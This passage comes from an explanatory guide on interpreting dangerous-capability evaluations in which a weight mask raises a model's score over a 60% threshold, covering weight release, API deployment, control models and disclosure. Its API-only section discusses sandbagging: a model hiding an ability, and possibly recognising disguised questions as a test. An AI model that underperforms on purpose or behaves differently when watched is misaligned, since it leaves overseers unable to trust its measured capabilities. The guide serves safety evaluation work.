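There is much stronger evidence that the mask improves the model's score than that it raises the score above the threshold. If the mask corrects 116 answers and makes 24 correct answers wrong, the gain is 23 points, with an interval of about 18 to 28.

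### Released weights, with fine-tuning at 71%

The developer plans to release the weights. Its staff fine-tune the model on public data, at a cost an attacker could afford, and the fine-tuned model scores 71%. Attackers can choose the best method available, so the model crosses the threshold without the mask. The interval for the fine-tuned score, 66.6% to 75.4%, is entirely above the 60% threshold, so the decision no longer depends on whether the masked score is really above 60%.

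The evaluator records 71% as the deciding score, along with the data and computing power used to reach it, and lists 64% as a lower result from another method. This decision doesn't require control tests on the mask.

A closer look at the fine-tuning could reverse the decision, but another mask search couldn't. If the 71% depended on confidential laboratory records, and fine-tuning on public data gave only 52%, the mask would again give the highest score available to most attackers. The evaluator would then have to run the controls after all. The decision could also change if the fine-tuned model failed at a more realistic task, such as finding faults in a laboratory procedure.

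Masking the fine-tuned model is worth trying if the developer has a higher threshold too, say at 80%, with stricter safeguards.

### Released weights, with fine-tuning at 55%

Now suppose fine-tuning reaches only 55%, after an effort as large as the one Wallace and colleagues assumed for a determined attacker, with millions of dollars of computing. The interval is 50.1% to 59.9%, so without the masked score the developer could have argued that the model was just below the threshold. The same 55% from a short attack like those Che and colleagues ran would have been much weaker support for that argument.

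The mask passes its controls. Random masks that remove the same share of each layer average 40%. A model trained without the subject reaches 33% after the same search with the same number of attempts. The masked model scores 62% on a topic missing from the search data.

Another control worth borrowing comes from Niyigaba and colleagues, who compared their chosen attention heads with three kinds of random set, drawing 20 of each. The first kind could include any heads, the second had the same number from each layer, and the third matched how well connected the heads were. For a weight mask, the equivalent of the third kind might be a random mask that removes weights of similar size, since removing large weights tends to disturb a model more.

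The 64% is now the highest valid score, so the developer should base its decision on it, even though its interval includes 60%. The developer should hold the release and provisionally treat the model as over the threshold, since it can make up a delay of a few weeks but can't undo a mistaken release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI took similar precautions before reaching a final judgement on Astra, including isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection of the weights.

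During the delay, the evaluator could test the same mask on 1,200 new questions. A score of 63% would put the whole interval above the line, at 60.3% to 65.7%, and a score of 57% would put it below, at 54.2% to 59.8%. If the score were near 60%, the developer would have to rely on its safety margin.

The developer might make better use of the time by fine-tuning the masked model, as an attacker could. If this brought the score to 70%, the model would be clearly over the threshold, and the noise in the masked score would no longer matter. The developer's best hope of reversing the decision is to show that realistic attackers could neither find such a mask themselves nor download one.

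### API-only deployment

The same mask passes the same controls, but the developer will keep the weights and sell access through an API. The evaluator has to find out why the model scores only 41% without the mask. It helps to test the helpful-only version, and separately to hide the questions inside ordinary work so that they don't look like a test.

| Result | Threshold for misuse by customers | Threshold for misaligned AI |
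|---|---|---|
| Refusals: helpful-only version scores 63% | Count the 63% | Count the 63% |
| Sandbagging: shipped model scores 61% on the hidden questions | Count the 61% | Count the 64% |
| No explanation: both tests give about 42% | Set the 64% aside if a thorough search for prompts fails | Count the 64% provisionally |

Suppose the shipped model declined 120 of the 400 questions and the helpful-only version answered them. The masked score then adds nothing, since it exceeds the helpful-only score by only four correct answers. After counting the 63% toward the threshold, the developer can argue that refusals, filters and monitoring make customer misuse unlikely. Refusals are a much weaker safeguard against a misaligned model, because they depend on the model's own behaviour, and the threshold exists because that behaviour may not be trustworthy.

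If the shipped model scores 61% on the hidden questions, the gap from 41% is far too large to be chance, and customers may get the ability without a mask. Sandbagging also weakens the common argument that a misaligned model isn't capable enough to carry out sabotage. Anthropic accepts that a developer may rely heavily on this argument when the risk is merely plausible. A score of 41% on a sabotage test could support it, but at 64% the developer would need other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, or signs that the model isn't inclined to deceive.

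When neither test explains the gap, the decision depends mostly on the threshold. For customer misuse, failing to find a prompt that works is a good reason to set the masked score aside. It is weaker evidence about a misaligned model, which might have recognised that the hidden questions were also a test. A better-disguised test could weaken the case for counting the 64%, for example if the evaluator watched the model do real work for several weeks and saw no sign of the ability. For misuse, a single prompt that raised the score past the threshold would be enough to reverse the decision.

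The four-point margin over the threshold also matters differently for customer misuse and sandbagging. With customer misuse, the developer can run more tests before making costly changes, because it can add filters or withdraw access later. With sandbagging, sampling error is probably a smaller problem than incomplete recovery. Masks often recover only part of a hidden ability, so the model's true ability could be well above 64%.

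### A control model that reaches 61%

Suppose instead that the evaluator runs the mask search on a model of the same size that was not trained on the subject. That model scores 27% without a mask and 61% with one. The original model's masked score of 64% is only three points higher, with an interval of about −4 to 10 for the difference, so the search and its examples could account for nearly all of that score.

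The masked score is therefore weak evidence about the original model. The distance to the 60% line hardly matters now, because the uncertain quantity is the gap between the two masked models. The evaluator would need about 2,000 questions to distinguish a three-point gap from zero, or fewer if they compared the models question by question, as Miller recommends. Even a confirmed gap would show only that the original model contributed a few points.

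Even so, the original model probably contains some knowledge of the subject, because without masks it beats the control by 14 points, which is too much to put down to chance. It may even contain a lot, but a search this powerful can't show whether it does.

The evaluator records the 64% as inconclusive, with the 61% beside it. If the model is available only through an API, the masked score doesn't count toward any threshold, and the decision rests on other evidence. If the weights are released, the score counts toward any threshold that concerns what people can do with the model, because an attacker with the same data could still learn the mask and reach 64%. But the attacker could do almost as well with the control model. If that model is already public, the release adds little risk, and the developer can argue this when deciding whether to go ahead.

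The most useful further test is to limit the search, for example by letting the mask remove only 1,000 weights or by learning it from 50 examples instead of 2,000. If the original model then reached 62% and the control stayed at 30%, the mask would have revealed an ability the original model already had, and the 62% would count under the same rules as before. The evaluator should also repeat the test with the answer options hidden to rule out a multiple-choice trick.

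### What to disclose

A reader who sees only "64% with a mask" can't tell which of these decisions applies. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the methods of elicitation, including any fine-tuning data and limits on resources. They also ask for the uncertainty, the number of runs, and whether the developer set its cut-offs before testing. Adapted to masks, a record for the release with fine-tuning at 55% might look like this:

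| Item | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate with refusal training, no filters |
| Threshold | 60%, set before testing |
| Type of mask | Learned, one entry per weight, all layers |
| Weights removed | 1% of 8 billion |
| Search data | 2,000 public biology questions, none from the test |
| Masks tried | 20, with the best chosen on a separate set of 400 questions |
| Scores | 41% unmasked, 64% masked (59.3% to 68.7%), on 400 new questions |
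| Controls | Random masks 40%, model without the knowledge 33%, new topic 62% |
| Best fine-tuned score | 55% (50.1% to 59.9%) |
| Fine-tuning budget | $2 million of computing, 30 runs, public data |

A mask that removes 1% of eight billion weights could store up to about 650 million bits, so a reader should check the controls carefully. The reader needs to know how many masks were tried, because the control model should have had the same number of attempts. If the 55% were reported without the fine-tuning budget, nobody could tell whether fine-tuning had failed or had barely been tried.

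The record should also give the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's answers are, and the evaluator should keep it the same for every score. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% without any change to the model.

Some of this information could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The mask and the exact search procedure are sensitive in this way, particularly when the weights are public. The scores, the controls and the fine-tuning budget can usually be published.

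The EU Code also requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. If a developer has chosen not to count an API-only model's masked score, those conditions include the release or theft of the model's weights and the discovery of a prompt that elicits the same capability as the mask.
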